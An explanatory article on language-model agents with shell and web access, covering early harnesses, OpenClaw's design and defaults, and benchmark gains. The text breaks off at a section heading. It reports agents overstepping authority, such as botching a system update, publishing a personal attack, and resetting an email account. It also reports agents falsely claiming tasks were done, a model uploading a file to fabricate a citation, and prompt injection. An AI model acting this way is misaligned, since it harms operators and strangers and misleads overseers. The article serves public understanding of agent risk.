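# Language models with terminal and internet access: what the access makes possible, and why individuals who grant it cause concern

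## Background: terminals, web access and the people who connect models to them

On its own, a language model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude takes in text and returns text. Connecting it to a terminal requires a second program that finds the commands in the model's output and runs them. If the computer is online, those commands can also fetch web pages, send messages and log in to other machines. Private individuals have been building such set-ups since the end of 2022, and since early 2026 they have mostly been able to download one ready-made.

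### Text that a person reads and text that a computer runs

A woman with several hundred files in her downloads folder asks a chatbot how to tidy it. The chatbot advises her to make one folder for invoices and another for photographs, and to delete the old installers. If she gives the same request to a model with access to her terminal, its reply contains a command that lists the files. Software on her computer runs the command and sends the list back to the model as new text. The next reply contains commands that create folders and move files into them, and a later one may contain a command that deletes the installers. This can be the same model that gave the advice, but a mistake that would have done nothing until she acted on it can now delete her tax records.

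A terminal, or shell, is a text interface where users type commands to run programs, change files and connect to other machines. Programmers and system administrators have worked this way for decades, so there is a command for nearly everything a computer can do, and the text that language models learn from contains many examples.

The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It sends the model the conversation so far, carries out the tool calls in the model's output and returns the results. A tool call is a structured piece of text that specifies an action, such as a command to run or a web address to fetch. An agent is a language model that uses a harness to act over many steps towards a goal.

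The woman with the untidy folder is the agent's operator (called the "owner" in some studies), the person who sets it up, grants its permissions and can switch it off. The provider is the company that supplies the model, usually over the internet. Usually the model runs on the provider's machines and its commands run on hers. She could confine the agent to a sandbox, a separate environment meant to limit what its commands can reach, such as one containing only a copy of the downloads folder. An open experiment is an agent run by an individual or small group on ordinary equipment connected to the live internet. If she runs the agent on her everyday laptop with a live connection, she is conducting one, even if she doesn't think of it as an experiment.

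A model can also produce text that looks like a terminal session when there is no terminal. In December 2022 Jonas Degrave asked ChatGPT to act as a Linux computer, and it answered his commands with a plausible list of directories and the contents of a file he had just "created". Hackaday's *A VM in an AI* (2022) located this machine in "the model's synthetic imagination", which is roughly accurate, since the model had predicted every line of the output. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) described the same confusion about web access, with people pasting web addresses into ChatGPT and asking for summaries at a time when it could not open them. A transcript in which a model appears to have done something on a computer is therefore weak evidence that anything happened, because the text has no effect on a computer unless a harness executes it.

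### Alice, Auto-GPT and the first home-made agents

In 2021 OpenAI's research system WebGPT let a version of GPT-3, a predecessor of the ChatGPT models, use a text-based browser on the live internet. Hobbyists followed within days of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. On 5 December a programmer with the username greshake (2022) opened *Alice*, a public code repository for a program that gave ChatGPT access to a real terminal.

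Alice ran a loop that later harnesses still use in some form. The user typed a request, and ChatGPT answered with one or more commands, or in plain language if it needed none. The program ran the commands in order and was designed to let the user accept, skip or refuse them. It then sent ChatGPT the terminal's output and a status code, a number that shows whether a command succeeded. ChatGPT either corrected its commands or summed up the result for the user.

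The program did not work very well. ChatGPT sometimes invented the terminal's output, mixed explanations into the commands and kept replying that it had no access to a computer, so the program inserted extra text at every step to keep it in the required format. Tasks with many steps mostly failed, so greshake did not think ChatGPT could escape a sandbox, but expected the question to come up again with more capable models and wanted the discussion to start early. The project's notes included an instruction to check every command and its output, but also a sample request to build a small web application "unattended".

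Alice did not run as published, because OpenAI did not yet offer programmers an official connection to ChatGPT and greshake withheld the unofficial one. GPT-3 did have an official connection, open to anyone with an account. That same month Mandis (2022), in *Ask a computer! A toy powered by GPT-3 and reckless abandon*, published a tool that had GPT-3 turn a question about the user's computer into a script, ran whatever the model returned, and passed the output back to the model for an answer. Mandis called running the model's response this way "completely reckless" and advised people not to use the tool.

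Before the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, a contributor to an online forum asked what was stopping anyone from connecting a language model to a shell with internet access that afternoon. The design needed a paid OpenAI account and a short script that would pass any text between two markers to the shell. The writer, who did not intend to build it, imagined it converting a program from one format to another, comparing two companies as investments, spreading a false rumour about a politician through a growing set of automated accounts, and designing an improved version of itself. One reply held that GPT-3.5 could not break most of these jobs into manageable parts, and another expected that limit to disappear before long. The obstacle was that models then handled long tasks poorly. Nobody pointed to a technical obstacle to connecting the model to the shell, and there was none, because OpenAI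 sold access to its models so that customers would write programs around them.

Auto-GPT, which appeared in spring 2023, brought the idea to a much larger public. A chatbot waits for a new prompt after every answer, but Auto-GPT's user supplied only a high-level goal, and the model wrote a plan and carried it out step by step, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*. The newsletter found that such agents planned poorly and repeated their own mistakes, but it still counted them as a step towards dangerous deployment because they limited human oversight. Among Auto-GPT's first uses was ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity, which got no further than posting a tweet. Not every hobbyist wanted that much autonomy. Taelin (2023) described programs like AutoGPT as "too heavy and autonomous" in *ChatSH*, a tool from May of that year that let GPT run shell scripts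 from a chat.

Companies also connected models to live systems, sometimes before individuals did. In March 2023, OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT use the web and outside services. The commentary *GPT-4 Plugs In* harshly criticized one of the first, Zapier, which links a user's private accounts to one another, and quoted OpenAI's warning that plugins might take "harmful or unintended actions".

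### Coding agents and OpenClaw

A harness takes very little code. In *hubcap.php*, Willison (2023) described a 24-line script by Dave Hulbert that took a goal, then repeatedly requested the next shell command from a model and ran it. Its only safeguard was a three-second pause before each command, during which the user could stop the program.

AI companies meanwhile turned the same loop into products for programmers. Anthropic's Claude Code, released in 2025, is a coding agent that writes and tests software by editing files and running commands in the operator's own terminal. It normally asks the operator to approve new actions, but an option with "dangerously" in its name turns the approvals off. Coding agents of this kind were still designed for someone at the keyboard. Willison (2026) wrote in February that control from a phone and scheduled tasks were two attractions of the newer personal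 agents. Anthropic was adding versions of both that week.

The best known of these personal agents is OpenClaw, which the programmer Peter Steinberger began as a weekend project in Austria. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* says it appeared in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. But the project's file history, which Willison extracted, shows that the first version, dated 24 November 2025, was called Warelay and was described as a relay for WhatsApp messages. The phrase "personal AI assistant" was added on 19 December. The project was renamed Clawdbot on 4 January 2026 and, after a few days as Moltbot, became OpenClaw on 30 January. It thus started as a messaging tool and became a general-purpose agent over the following weeks.

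OpenClaw is a harness, though Fortune (2026) made the common mistake of calling it an open-source model. It runs in the background on the operator's machine, takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps and sends requests to a model the operator chooses. *Agents Unleashed* gave the default models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Llama is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's involvement, in which case no provider could cut the agent off.

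Steinberger announced on 15 February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. He had been losing up to $10,000 a month on servers, according to Fortune. OpenClaw passed to a non-profit foundation whose major donors include OpenAI.

### How many people run one

The usual measure of OpenClaw's popularity is its stars on GitHub, the site where the project publishes its code. It had about 114,000 by the end of January 2026 and 196,000 by mid-February. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks, which are copies of the code under other people's accounts, by 26 August, and ranks the project as the fastest-growing in the site's history. But a star is a bookmark that anyone can add with one click without installing the software, and many people who run OpenClaw have probably never visited the page.

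The OpenClaw Foundation's launch announcement in the summer of 2026 gave a far larger number, 4.5 million "new claws" every week, without defining a claw. That rate would add up to some 234 million a year, which is more plausible as a count of software downloads, many of them repeated or automatic, than as a count of people. Far fewer people helped develop the project. The AI Corner quotes Steinberger as saying that more than 18,000 people had reported a problem or proposed a change in eight months, and that almost 3,000 had code in the project. There are presumably well over 18,000 operators, but none of these figures measures their number.

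A good share of the first-time contributors whose changes the project accepted were not software developers, one of the maintainers told GitHub. They had a specific problem and used an agent to write the fix. Installation was difficult for such people at first, and Rudolph (2026) reports in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* that the large release of 30 August began as an effort to make it easier. Some enthusiasts bought separate hardware to run the agent. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy went to buy a Mac Mini for this, the shop assistant told him they were selling quickly.

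Karpathy called the whole category "claws", and the word stuck because many similar projects soon followed OpenClaw. One of them, NanoClaw, has a core of about 4,000 lines and by default runs everything in containers, a common type of sandbox. Nvidia and Microsoft built business versions on OpenClaw. Meta launched a personal agent, Muse, in September 2026 and acknowledged OpenClaw as the inspiration. ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026), an automated summary of a report in The Decoder, puts its daily users at over 250,000. Because Muse is a company's consumer product, these figures don't show how many people run agents on their own machines, but they do suggest that demand reaches well beyond programmers. Since the code is public and a harness's core can be as small as NanoClaw's, the capability would remain if any one project disappeared.

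### Where the harm comes from

The evidence on these agents separates three sources of harm, and a measure that works against one may do nothing about the others.

The agent itself can overreach by taking actions its operator didn't authorise in order to complete a task. An early case involved Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and had written a harness of a few hundred lines that ran Claude's commands on his laptop. In 2024 he told the agent to find his desktop computer on the network and connect to it. Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence* quotes him as saying he expected it to stop there. The agent went on to examine the desktop and start a software update, which it botched, although the request was harmless and nobody had attacked the system.

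Outsiders can also take control of someone else's agent through prompt injection, which means putting instructions in text the agent will read. An agent reads web pages, emails and files written by strangers, and it receives its operator's instructions in the same plain English, so it can treat a stranger's text as an instruction. This can happen even if the operator was careful and the model follows instructions faithfully.

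The remaining source is the operator, who may give an agent harmful instructions, or grant it broad permissions and stop watching. From outside, this can be hard to distinguish from the agent overreaching on its own. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used charting library, after he rejected its code. Willison thought it plausible that the agent had done this on its own, and could not tell whether its owner was paying any attention. He also noted that an operator can easily prompt an agent to behave this way while staying in full control. The published attack would look the same in either case, so finding out what happened would require the operator's instructions and the agent's logs.

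## How an agent runs on a person's computer, step by step

OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, part of the project's documentation, divides the harness's work on a chat message into six stages: taking in the message, assembling the context, calling the model, executing tools, sending the reply and saving the session. The context is all the text that the model receives in one call. In simplified form, the program looks like this:

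```
context = instructions + tools and skills + conversation so far + new message
repeat:
    if context is too long: replace its older part with a summary
    output = ask the model (context)
    if output contains no tool call: stop repeating
    result = execute the tool call
    context = context + output + result
send the last output as the reply
save the conversation
```

The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to send the whole context each time. The loop ends when the model returns text without a tool call. OpenClaw also aborts any run that lasts longer than 48 hours, unless the operator sets another limit. It performs only one run at a time within a session (a continuous conversation with its own saved history), so that two messages in the same chat can't trigger commands that interfere with each other.

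### One request, from message to reply

Suppose a man on a train sends his agent a WhatsApp message asking it to "check my email and reply where needed". The agent, OpenClaw, is running in the background on his laptop at home. The laptop also has a command-line mail program that already stores his password.

WhatsApp delivers the message to the laptop. OpenClaw confirms that it comes from an approved sender, finds the right session and assembles the context. Before anything has accessed the mailbox, the model receives several pages of text containing OpenClaw's general instructions, the man's own instruction files, descriptions of the available tools and skills, the recent conversation and his new message.

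The model's first output contains a command that lists unread emails. The laptop runs it, and the mail program contacts the server and prints the senders and subject lines of five emails. OpenClaw adds this list to the context and calls the model again. Two of the five look like newsletters, so the model's next output contains a command that opens the other three. The laptop fetches them, and OpenClaw adds their full text, written by other people, to the same context as the man's request.

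One email is from a dental practice that wants him to confirm an appointment on Thursday. The model returns a command that looks up Thursday in his calendar. The result shows that he is free, so the model returns another command that sends a confirmation. This is the first step that affects another person, but the harness handles it exactly as it handled the listing of emails. The practice receives an ordinary message from the man's address. The model then returns two sentences without a tool call, reporting that it has confirmed the dental appointment and left a question from his landlord for him to answer. OpenClaw sends them to WhatsApp and saves the conversation.

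The man never explained what "where needed" meant, so the model's output determined that the dentist would get an answer and the landlord would not. He reads two sentences about it on his phone, while the full list of commands stays in a transcript on the laptop.

### The gateway, the shell and the browser

OpenClaw's gateway is a background program that runs all the time and links the chat apps to the model. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, it holds the chat connections, settings and credentials, and applies the restrictions the operator has chosen. It needs a machine that stays on. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* suggests a laptop for testing, and an old desktop or a small rented server for continuous use. Unless the model runs on the operator's own computer, the text of any email it works on goes to the model's provider, because the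 model can only work on text in its context.

Shell commands normally run under the user account that started the gateway, so the operating system treats them as if the operator had typed them. OpenClaw's *Exec tool* explains that they can create, edit or delete files wherever that account can. Switching off the separate file-editing tools doesn't make the shell read-only. On most computers, changing system files still requires an administrator's password. A command can keep running in the background after the model has sent its final reply.

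The agent can operate a browser by opening tabs, reading pages, clicking and typing. OpenClaw provides a separate browser profile for this, isolated from the operator's own. It starts without his logins, which makes it safer but less useful for anything that needs an account. OpenClaw's *Browser profiles* lists two alternatives that work in the operator's signed-in Chrome. With one, Chrome asks for permission when OpenClaw first attaches, so someone has to be at the computer. The other uses a browser extension and doesn't need anyone there. OpenClaw rates attaching to the signed-in browser as higher-risk because the agent can act inside the operator's logged-in accounts. A shop or a bank would have little reason to treat the agent's clicks differently from the account holder's.

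### Instruction files, memory and skills

An OpenClaw agent's character and memory are plain text files in a folder called the workspace. On first launch a short dialogue asks the operator to name the agent, choose its personality and enter some basic information. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes what each file is for:

- AGENTS.md contains the operating instructions, such as rules and priorities.
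- SOUL.md sets the persona, tone and boundaries. Such a file later became evidence in the case of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh.
- USER.md records the operator's preferences, relationships and current projects.
- MEMORY.md keeps facts and decisions for the long term, and a separate file for each day keeps a detailed log.

OpenClaw loads the instructions, the persona and the user file at the start of every session. It loads MEMORY.md only in the operator's private main session, so that personal details don't end up in a group chat. The daily logs mostly stay on disk until the agent looks something up in them.

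The agent can edit all of these files, including its own operating instructions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) notes this in its report on a two-week test of OpenClaw agents by twenty AI researchers. The agent "learns" only through such edits. If the man writes that he never wants to see newsletters, the agent can add a line to USER.md, and the model will receive that line in later sessions. The model will also keep receiving a mistaken line until someone removes it.

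A rule in these files doesn't block any command. Writing "never delete email" in AGENTS.md changes the text that the model receives, which will probably change its output, but a command that deletes email would still work. To prevent the deletion, the operator has to change what the gateway executes or what the mail account permits.

Skills extend the agent in a similar way. Each is a package containing a text file that explains a capability, such as handling a calendar, and often code as well. OpenClaw puts information about the installed skills into the context. Skills in the agent's workspace take precedence over others with the same name. Operators can download skills that strangers wrote, and attackers have published malicious ones.

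With a shell, an agent can also install ordinary software. Bau Lab, the Northeastern University research group that ran many of the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, describes on its web page *OpenClaw AI Agents* how agents installed a program to connect to their email, repaired missing browser components and wrote notes on how they had done it. According to the page, "Nobody told them how". But in the paper, which is the more careful account, Shapira and colleagues report that setting up the email accounts took significant human help, and that the agents readily asked for detailed instructions even after being told to act autonomously. The web page still gives a fair picture of what the set-up permits, because an agent that can use the computer can also change how it works.

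### Two timers that start work without a person

The man on the train started his agent with a message. OpenClaw can also start a run without one, using either of two timers.

The first is the heartbeat, which in OpenClaw's documentation from July 2026 goes off every 30 minutes by default, or every hour for operators who connect to Anthropic's models through an account login. The gateway sends the model a standard prompt with instructions to read a checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, and follow it strictly. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed code word and the gateway discards the reply. Otherwise the agent can do anything it could do in response to a message. By default, OpenClaw doesn't send the result to any chat app, so the operator may not hear what the agent did unless he changes this setting or the agent sends a message itself.

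A new OpenClaw installation makes no heartbeat calls to the model, because the *HEARTBEAT.md template* contains only comments and the gateway skips the call while the checklist is empty. A person or the agent itself can add the first task, since the checklist is a text file in the agent's workspace. An operator who asks the agent to keep the checklist up to date has therefore let it assign itself recurring work.

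The second timer runs scheduled jobs, often called cron jobs after the Unix program that does the same thing. The operator or the agent sets a time and a task, such as a summary of the news at seven every morning. According to OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, the gateway saves the job, wakes the agent when the job is due, and either sends the output to a chat or another program or doesn't deliver it. A heartbeat normally continues the main conversation with its full history, while a scheduled job can run in a fresh session. OpenClaw's newer documentation calls these jobs "automations" and has a section on migrating heartbeat tasks, so the division between the two timers may be changing.

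Shapira and colleagues found that their agents made little use of either timer in February 2026. The agents rarely created scheduled jobs unless the owner told them to, and many of the jobs failed to run until an OpenClaw update on 10 February fixed the fault. Before the update, most of the actions that seemed autonomous involved a person who had noticed a failure or prompted the agent by hand. These observations are ten months old and come from older models and an early version of the software, so they are weak evidence about how agents use the timers now.

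### What the agent can reach

On a personal computer, an agent with the default settings has access to all the local files, credentials and services. For the man with the laptop, that could include:

- his documents, photographs and downloaded bank statements;
- accounts that are already open in his mail program and other software, and in Chrome if he connects it;
- key files that let him log in to other computers or use paid online services;
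- OpenClaw's own folder, with its settings, chat credentials and transcripts of past conversations;
- other devices on his home network, which is how Buck Shlegeris's agent got to his desktop computer.

The workspace folder is only where commands start. A command that gives the full path to another folder will reach it unless the operator has turned on a sandbox.

The alternative is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own disk and operating system, which people often rent from a cloud company. Shapira and colleagues gave each of their agents a virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage. The agent finds only what someone has put on the machine, and the owner can grant access to one service at a time, for example permission to read a calendar without changing it. A mistaken command can destroy the virtual machine, but not files stored elsewhere, such as family photographs.

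Running the agent on a virtual or rented machine protects the operator more than anyone else. The agents in the study had email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted shell access, in some cases with administrator rights. An agent on a virtual machine can still email other people, just as it could from a laptop. Any key the operator copies to the machine is as exposed there as it was at home. A rented machine also runs day and night, even when the operator's laptop is closed.

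### What OpenClaw restricts by default

These were the defaults for an ordinary installation in the autumn of 2026:

| Setting | Default | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | Only from the same computer | Open it to other machines, with a login |
| Messages from strangers | Most chat apps return a pairing code and ignore the message | Approve individual senders |
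| Group chats | Only groups on an approved list, usually when someone mentions the agent | Extend the list |
| Messages the agent sends | Any conversation on any connected chat app | Confine it to the current app or conversation |
| Browser | Separate profile without the operator's logins | Connect the signed-in browser |
| Shell commands | Run without asking | Require approval, or block them |
| Sandbox | Off | Turn it on for some or all sessions |

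OpenClaw's *Security* calls the defaults conservative. That is fair for the rules on who can give the agent orders, but the rules on what it can do with an order are permissive, because each gateway is designed to serve one trusted operator, as OpenClaw states elsewhere. The pairing code keeps strangers out of the chat, but the dental practice in the example could reach the model without one because the man had asked the agent to read his email.

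OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists five settings an operator can choose for shell commands. The strictest blocks them all. A second runs only commands on an approved list, and a third runs those and asks about the rest. In the "auto" setting, a reviewer, also a language model, examines commands that are not on the list and can approve them, refuse them or refer them to a person. The default, "full", runs everything without asking. In *Safer Than YOLO*, the post that introduced the auto setting, OpenClaw's developers called running without prompts "too blunt as the only good answer for everyday use", but also wrote, "We are not changing the default today." According to the November 2026 documentation, "full" is still the default, and the reviewer can now approve medium-risk commands as well as low-risk ones.

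This default may be looser than it once was. In February, Shapira and colleagues described unrestricted shell access as a departure from OpenClaw's default settings. They had also removed other restrictions, so the comparison isn't exact.

Requiring approval makes the agent less useful when nobody is watching. If OpenClaw needs permission and can't reach anyone, it refuses the command. It can send approval requests to some chat apps, so the man on the train might approve each step from his phone, but he could answer the dentist himself in the same time.

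A sandbox limits the damage without requiring the man's approval for each command. In the standard version, commands run in a container with no network connection, no administrator rights and a mostly read-only file system. The operator can sandbox every session or every session except the main one. Under the second option, commands from the operator's own main conversation run directly on the computer. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* warns that this option is easy to misread. Blocking network access is a strong protection, but it would also stop the mail program in the example from fetching mail. To get the task done, the man would have to loosen the sandbox or give the agent another route to his inbox.

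### Where the loop breaks

Shapira and colleagues gave an agent almost the same instruction as the man on the train did, to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept replying to emails it had already answered, because nobody had specified when an email counted as dealt with. They first told the agent to devise its own way of keeping track, and eventually restricted it to unread emails. Getting this one instruction right took several days. Neither the end of the loop in the pseudocode nor the 48-hour limit prevents this problem, because both apply to a single run, and the next heartbeat can start another with the same instruction and inbox. OpenClaw's standard heartbeat prompt now includes the line "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats", which addresses the problem with another instruction. An agent that paid invoices would need a firmer safeguard, such as a record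 of payments that the program checks before it sends money.

The agent can also lose information it needs. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so OpenClaw summarises the older part of a long conversation, which its developers call compaction. Shortly before this, it prompts the agent to save anything important to its memory files. Whatever the agent leaves out of both the files and the summary is gone from the context, even if it remains in the transcript on disk. If the man wrote three weeks ago that the agent should never answer his landlord, that instruction may be lost. A scheduled job in a fresh session would start without it. The instruction is safer in AGENTS.md, which OpenClaw loads every time, but OpenClaw cuts off large instruction files, by default at 20,000 characters each and 60,000 in total. An agent that keeps adding rules to its own instructions could eventually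 push some of them past the limit.

The last fault is harder for the operator to notice, because no stage of the loop compares the final reply with the state of the machine. The model writes the reply from the context, and the results there can mislead, since a command may print reassuring output and then fail. In several cases, Shapira and colleagues found that agents reported a task as complete when the machine's state showed otherwise. Some said they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. One agent, which had no tool for deleting a single email, reset its whole email account to get rid of a secret and reported that the reset was complete. It had cut off its own access to the mail without properly checking that the secret was gone. The man on the train has only the two sentences on his phone to go by, and he would have to look in his sent folder to know whether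 the dentist got an answer.

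## What a terminal and the web add to a model's abilities

The man on the train also wants his agent to make a spreadsheet from 300 scanned receipts. A model in a chat window could recommend a program for this. With a shell, the model can first return a command that lists the software on his laptop. None of it reads text from images, so the next command downloads a free program that does. The model then writes a short script that passes the scans to this program, and tests it on three receipts. One date comes out with 14 as the month, because the receipt is American and puts the month before the day. The model corrects the script, runs it on all 300 scans and copies the spreadsheet to his office computer.

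### Why a shell covers most jobs

A developer can also give a model separate tools, such as one that reads a calendar and one that looks up the weather, but each does only what its developer planned for. The shell accepts any command, so the agent can handle tasks that nobody planned for. It can use all the software on the machine, anything it can download, and any program the model can write. It can also use other computers for which the user's account holds a key.

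An agent with a terminal can edit files through the shell and send email with a short script, even if it has no dedicated tools for either. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which proposes what investigators should record after an agent causes harm, says that an agent's tools play a significant role in such incidents. Its example is the agent that damaged Buck Shlegeris's desktop computer.

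The shell still has limits. Some programs work only through windows and buttons, and some services require a code sent to the owner's phone. ALE, which tests agents on tasks from 55 areas of work, gives a rough measure of the shell's range. BestHub's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE's Hardest Tier* reports that a version limited to the command line has tasks in 40 of those areas, but the best agent passed just 25.2% of that version's tasks. The tasks take from hours to weeks. Across ALE as a whole, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost an average of $15.70 per task and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 $3.80, so a private person could afford to try many.

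### What a model gains from seeing its errors

Execution feedback is the output a model receives after each command, such as an error message, a test result or a wrong date. People who copy scripts out of a chat window have to paste each error back into the chat. An agent gets the feedback within seconds and can try again without its operator present.

Noticing and retrying failed steps could make an agent much more likely to finish a long job. Suppose a job has 20 steps, each attempt at a step succeeds 95% of the time, and a single uncorrected failure ruins the result. An agent that never retries has about a 36% chance of finishing. If it notices every failure and retries once with the same odds, each step fails only 0.25% of the time, and the chance of finishing rises to about 95%.

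```
no retry:    0.95^20                              = 0.36
one retry:   (1 - 0.05 × 0.05)^20 = 0.9975^20     = 0.95
```

The chance of success rises from 36% to 95%, although the model is no better at any single step. The benefit depends heavily on how many failures the agent notices:

| Failed steps that the agent notices and retries once | Chance of completing 20 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps |
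|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.6% |
| Half | 59% | 7% |
| Four in five | 79% | 30% |
| All | 95% | 78% |

Software tests make many failures easy to notice, which is one reason agents do well at programming. Other mistakes produce no error message. If the script had read the American receipt of 3 April as 4 March, the spreadsheet would have looked fine. BestHub reports that a common failure on ALE is for agents to declare a task complete without verifying it, and Shapira and colleagues saw the same in their OpenClaw agents.

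The calculation also assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first. If a step fails because the agent lacks a password, trying again won't help. The steps may not be independent of one another either. In the extreme case, one fault, such as a broken internet connection, would cause every failure, so 95% of jobs would succeed without retries and retrying wouldn't help the rest. Some steps also can't be repeated safely. An agent that emails the receipts to the wrong person can send them again to the right one, but the first email has still gone out.

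Retrying can also lead a model to look for a way round a restriction that somebody set on purpose. A refusal such as "permission denied" reaches the model in the same way as a message about a misspelt file name, and the model may respond to both with the same persistence.

### The same models with and without tools

Developers regularly publish scores for one model with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. R&D World (2026) collected such scores in June from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents, and Vellum published scores for three models in September:

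| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | R&D World |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | R&D World |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | Vellum |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | R&D World |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | Vellum |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | R&D World |
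| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | Vellum |

Tools raised every model's score. With tools, Opus 4.8 scored almost exactly the same as Fable 5, from the next generation of Claude models, did without them. The gain tended to be smaller for models that scored higher without tools. Those models may have needed to look up less, or the questions they still missed may be impossible to settle with a search or a calculation.

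In *Humanity's Last Exam*, the "with tools" setting gave Mythos Preview web search, page fetching, code execution and up to three million tokens (short pieces of text), with regular summaries to keep the context manageable, according to a summary by hugobowne. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra tokens. Anthropic also blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had another model check the transcripts for answers taken from such sites, and marked those answers wrong, so the gain is not simply the result of finding the answers online.

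An exam of this kind is a poor test of what a terminal adds, since it mostly requires knowledge and reasoning. On other tasks, the difference can be tiny or large. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* includes examples of both. On ChartQAPro, a test of reading charts, Mythos 5's scores with and without tools differed by about a point. On GDP.pdf, a set of 100 realistic requests about PDF documents, Fable 5 passed 29.8% in the standard set-up, 72.7% with an internal harness, and 87.6% with tools for running Python code. Code probably helps more with these documents than with a single chart because a program can search a long document and add up a column without skipping a line.

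Mowshowitz also noticed that Mythos 5 was often well ahead of Mythos Preview without Python but about level with it when both could use Python. On the exam, Mythos 5 likewise leads by 2.2 points without tools but trails by 0.2 with them. A good harness can make up for some of what an older model lacks, so someone with an older model and good tools may not be far behind someone with the newest one.

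Such a score measures the model and its harness together. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* discusses a result that rose from 63 to 99 when the adapter, the software connecting the model to the test, changed. It accepts both numbers as legitimate but objects to quoting either without the configuration.

### How well agents do on terminal, browsing and software tasks

For some tests there is no meaningful score without tools, because the task is to use them. SWE-bench Pro takes real problems from public software projects, and The Decoder says models have to solve them without help. BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. The Next Web (2026) reported OpenAI's results on a newer version of Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks in a terminal. These were among the best results published between June and September 2026, and newer models have probably raised some of them:

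| Test | Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | R&D World |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | The Next Web |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 80.3% | R&D World |
| BrowseComp, one agent | Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | R&D World |
| BrowseComp, several agents | Claude Mythos 5 | 93.3% | R&D World |
| OSWorld 2.0, strict scoring (operating a computer through its screen) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | Vellum |
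| ALE, command line only | Best agent tested | 25.2% | BestHub |

Agents now complete most of the terminal and software tasks that seemed hard a year or two ago, so test makers have written harder ones. In these tests, agents still usually failed at work that would take a person days or weeks. This is somewhat reassuring about what an unattended agent could achieve, but less so about what it could damage, since an agent that fails at its task can still delete a folder.

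### What a live connection adds

A model with a terminal on an offline computer can already do a lot of work, including all of the receipts job except the download and the last copy. An internet connection most obviously adds current information. A model's training ends at some date, and later prices, software updates and news are available to it only if they appear in its context.

Accounts matter more for safety, because many of them have a payment card attached. An agent that can pay can rent a more powerful computer than the laptop, and might run a copy of itself there. It could also pay a freelancer for work that can't be done by running commands. Even without money, it can ask people for things, and they may agree, as the dental practice did when it kept the man's appointment.

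The web also connects agents to one another, and cooperation can improve their results. On BrowseComp, Mythos 5 gained 5.3 points when several agents worked on the questions, and Opus 4.8 gained 4.2. The developer had arranged that cooperation, but in the summer of 2026 it emerged that far more agents had been cooperating on the public web without a developer arranging it.

### WebGPT and the case for read-only access

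An operator alarmed by all this might let an agent read the web but not write to it. OpenAI's researchers took roughly this approach with WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the web (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021). They gave the model a few commands for searching Bing, following links, scrolling, finding text on a page, quoting passages as references, and stopping. GPT-3 didn't know these commands, so the researchers trained it on about 6,000 examples of people using the same browser. They then collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and used them to select answers that people would prefer.

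The browsing model worked well for its time. In 56% of comparisons, human judges preferred the best version's answers to those of the people who had demonstrated how to use the browser. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true, and it outperformed plain GPT-3. But it had also received extra training, so these results don't isolate the effect of web access the way the 2026 scores are meant to.

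A short section of the WebGPT paper on the risks of live web access gives the example of a model that can fill in forms and edits Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. The human demonstrators might never have done this, but reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, would probably strengthen the behaviour if the model happened to try it. Nakano and colleagues judged the risk from WebGPT itself to be very low, because it could only send searches and follow existing links, and was far too weak to find a way around those limits. They argued that the burden of proof for giving models web access should grow with the models' capabilities, even during training, and suggested tripwire tests to catch exploitative behaviour early.

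Something like this example later happened. In September 2026, OpenAI described a model that had answered a question by running code, although its instructions also asked for a web citation. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the model uploaded a file to have something to cite. OpenAI had seen this more than once, first in October 2025.

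Limiting a model to following links is a weaker safeguard than it once seemed. Opening a web page sends a request containing text to somebody else's computer. The request normally changes nothing on the site, but this is a convention, and some old websites don't follow it. Even sites that do may log the requests, and a few publish their logs. A "read-only" restriction therefore relies on other people's websites behaving as the person who set it expects.

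### The agents that posted to DseWiki

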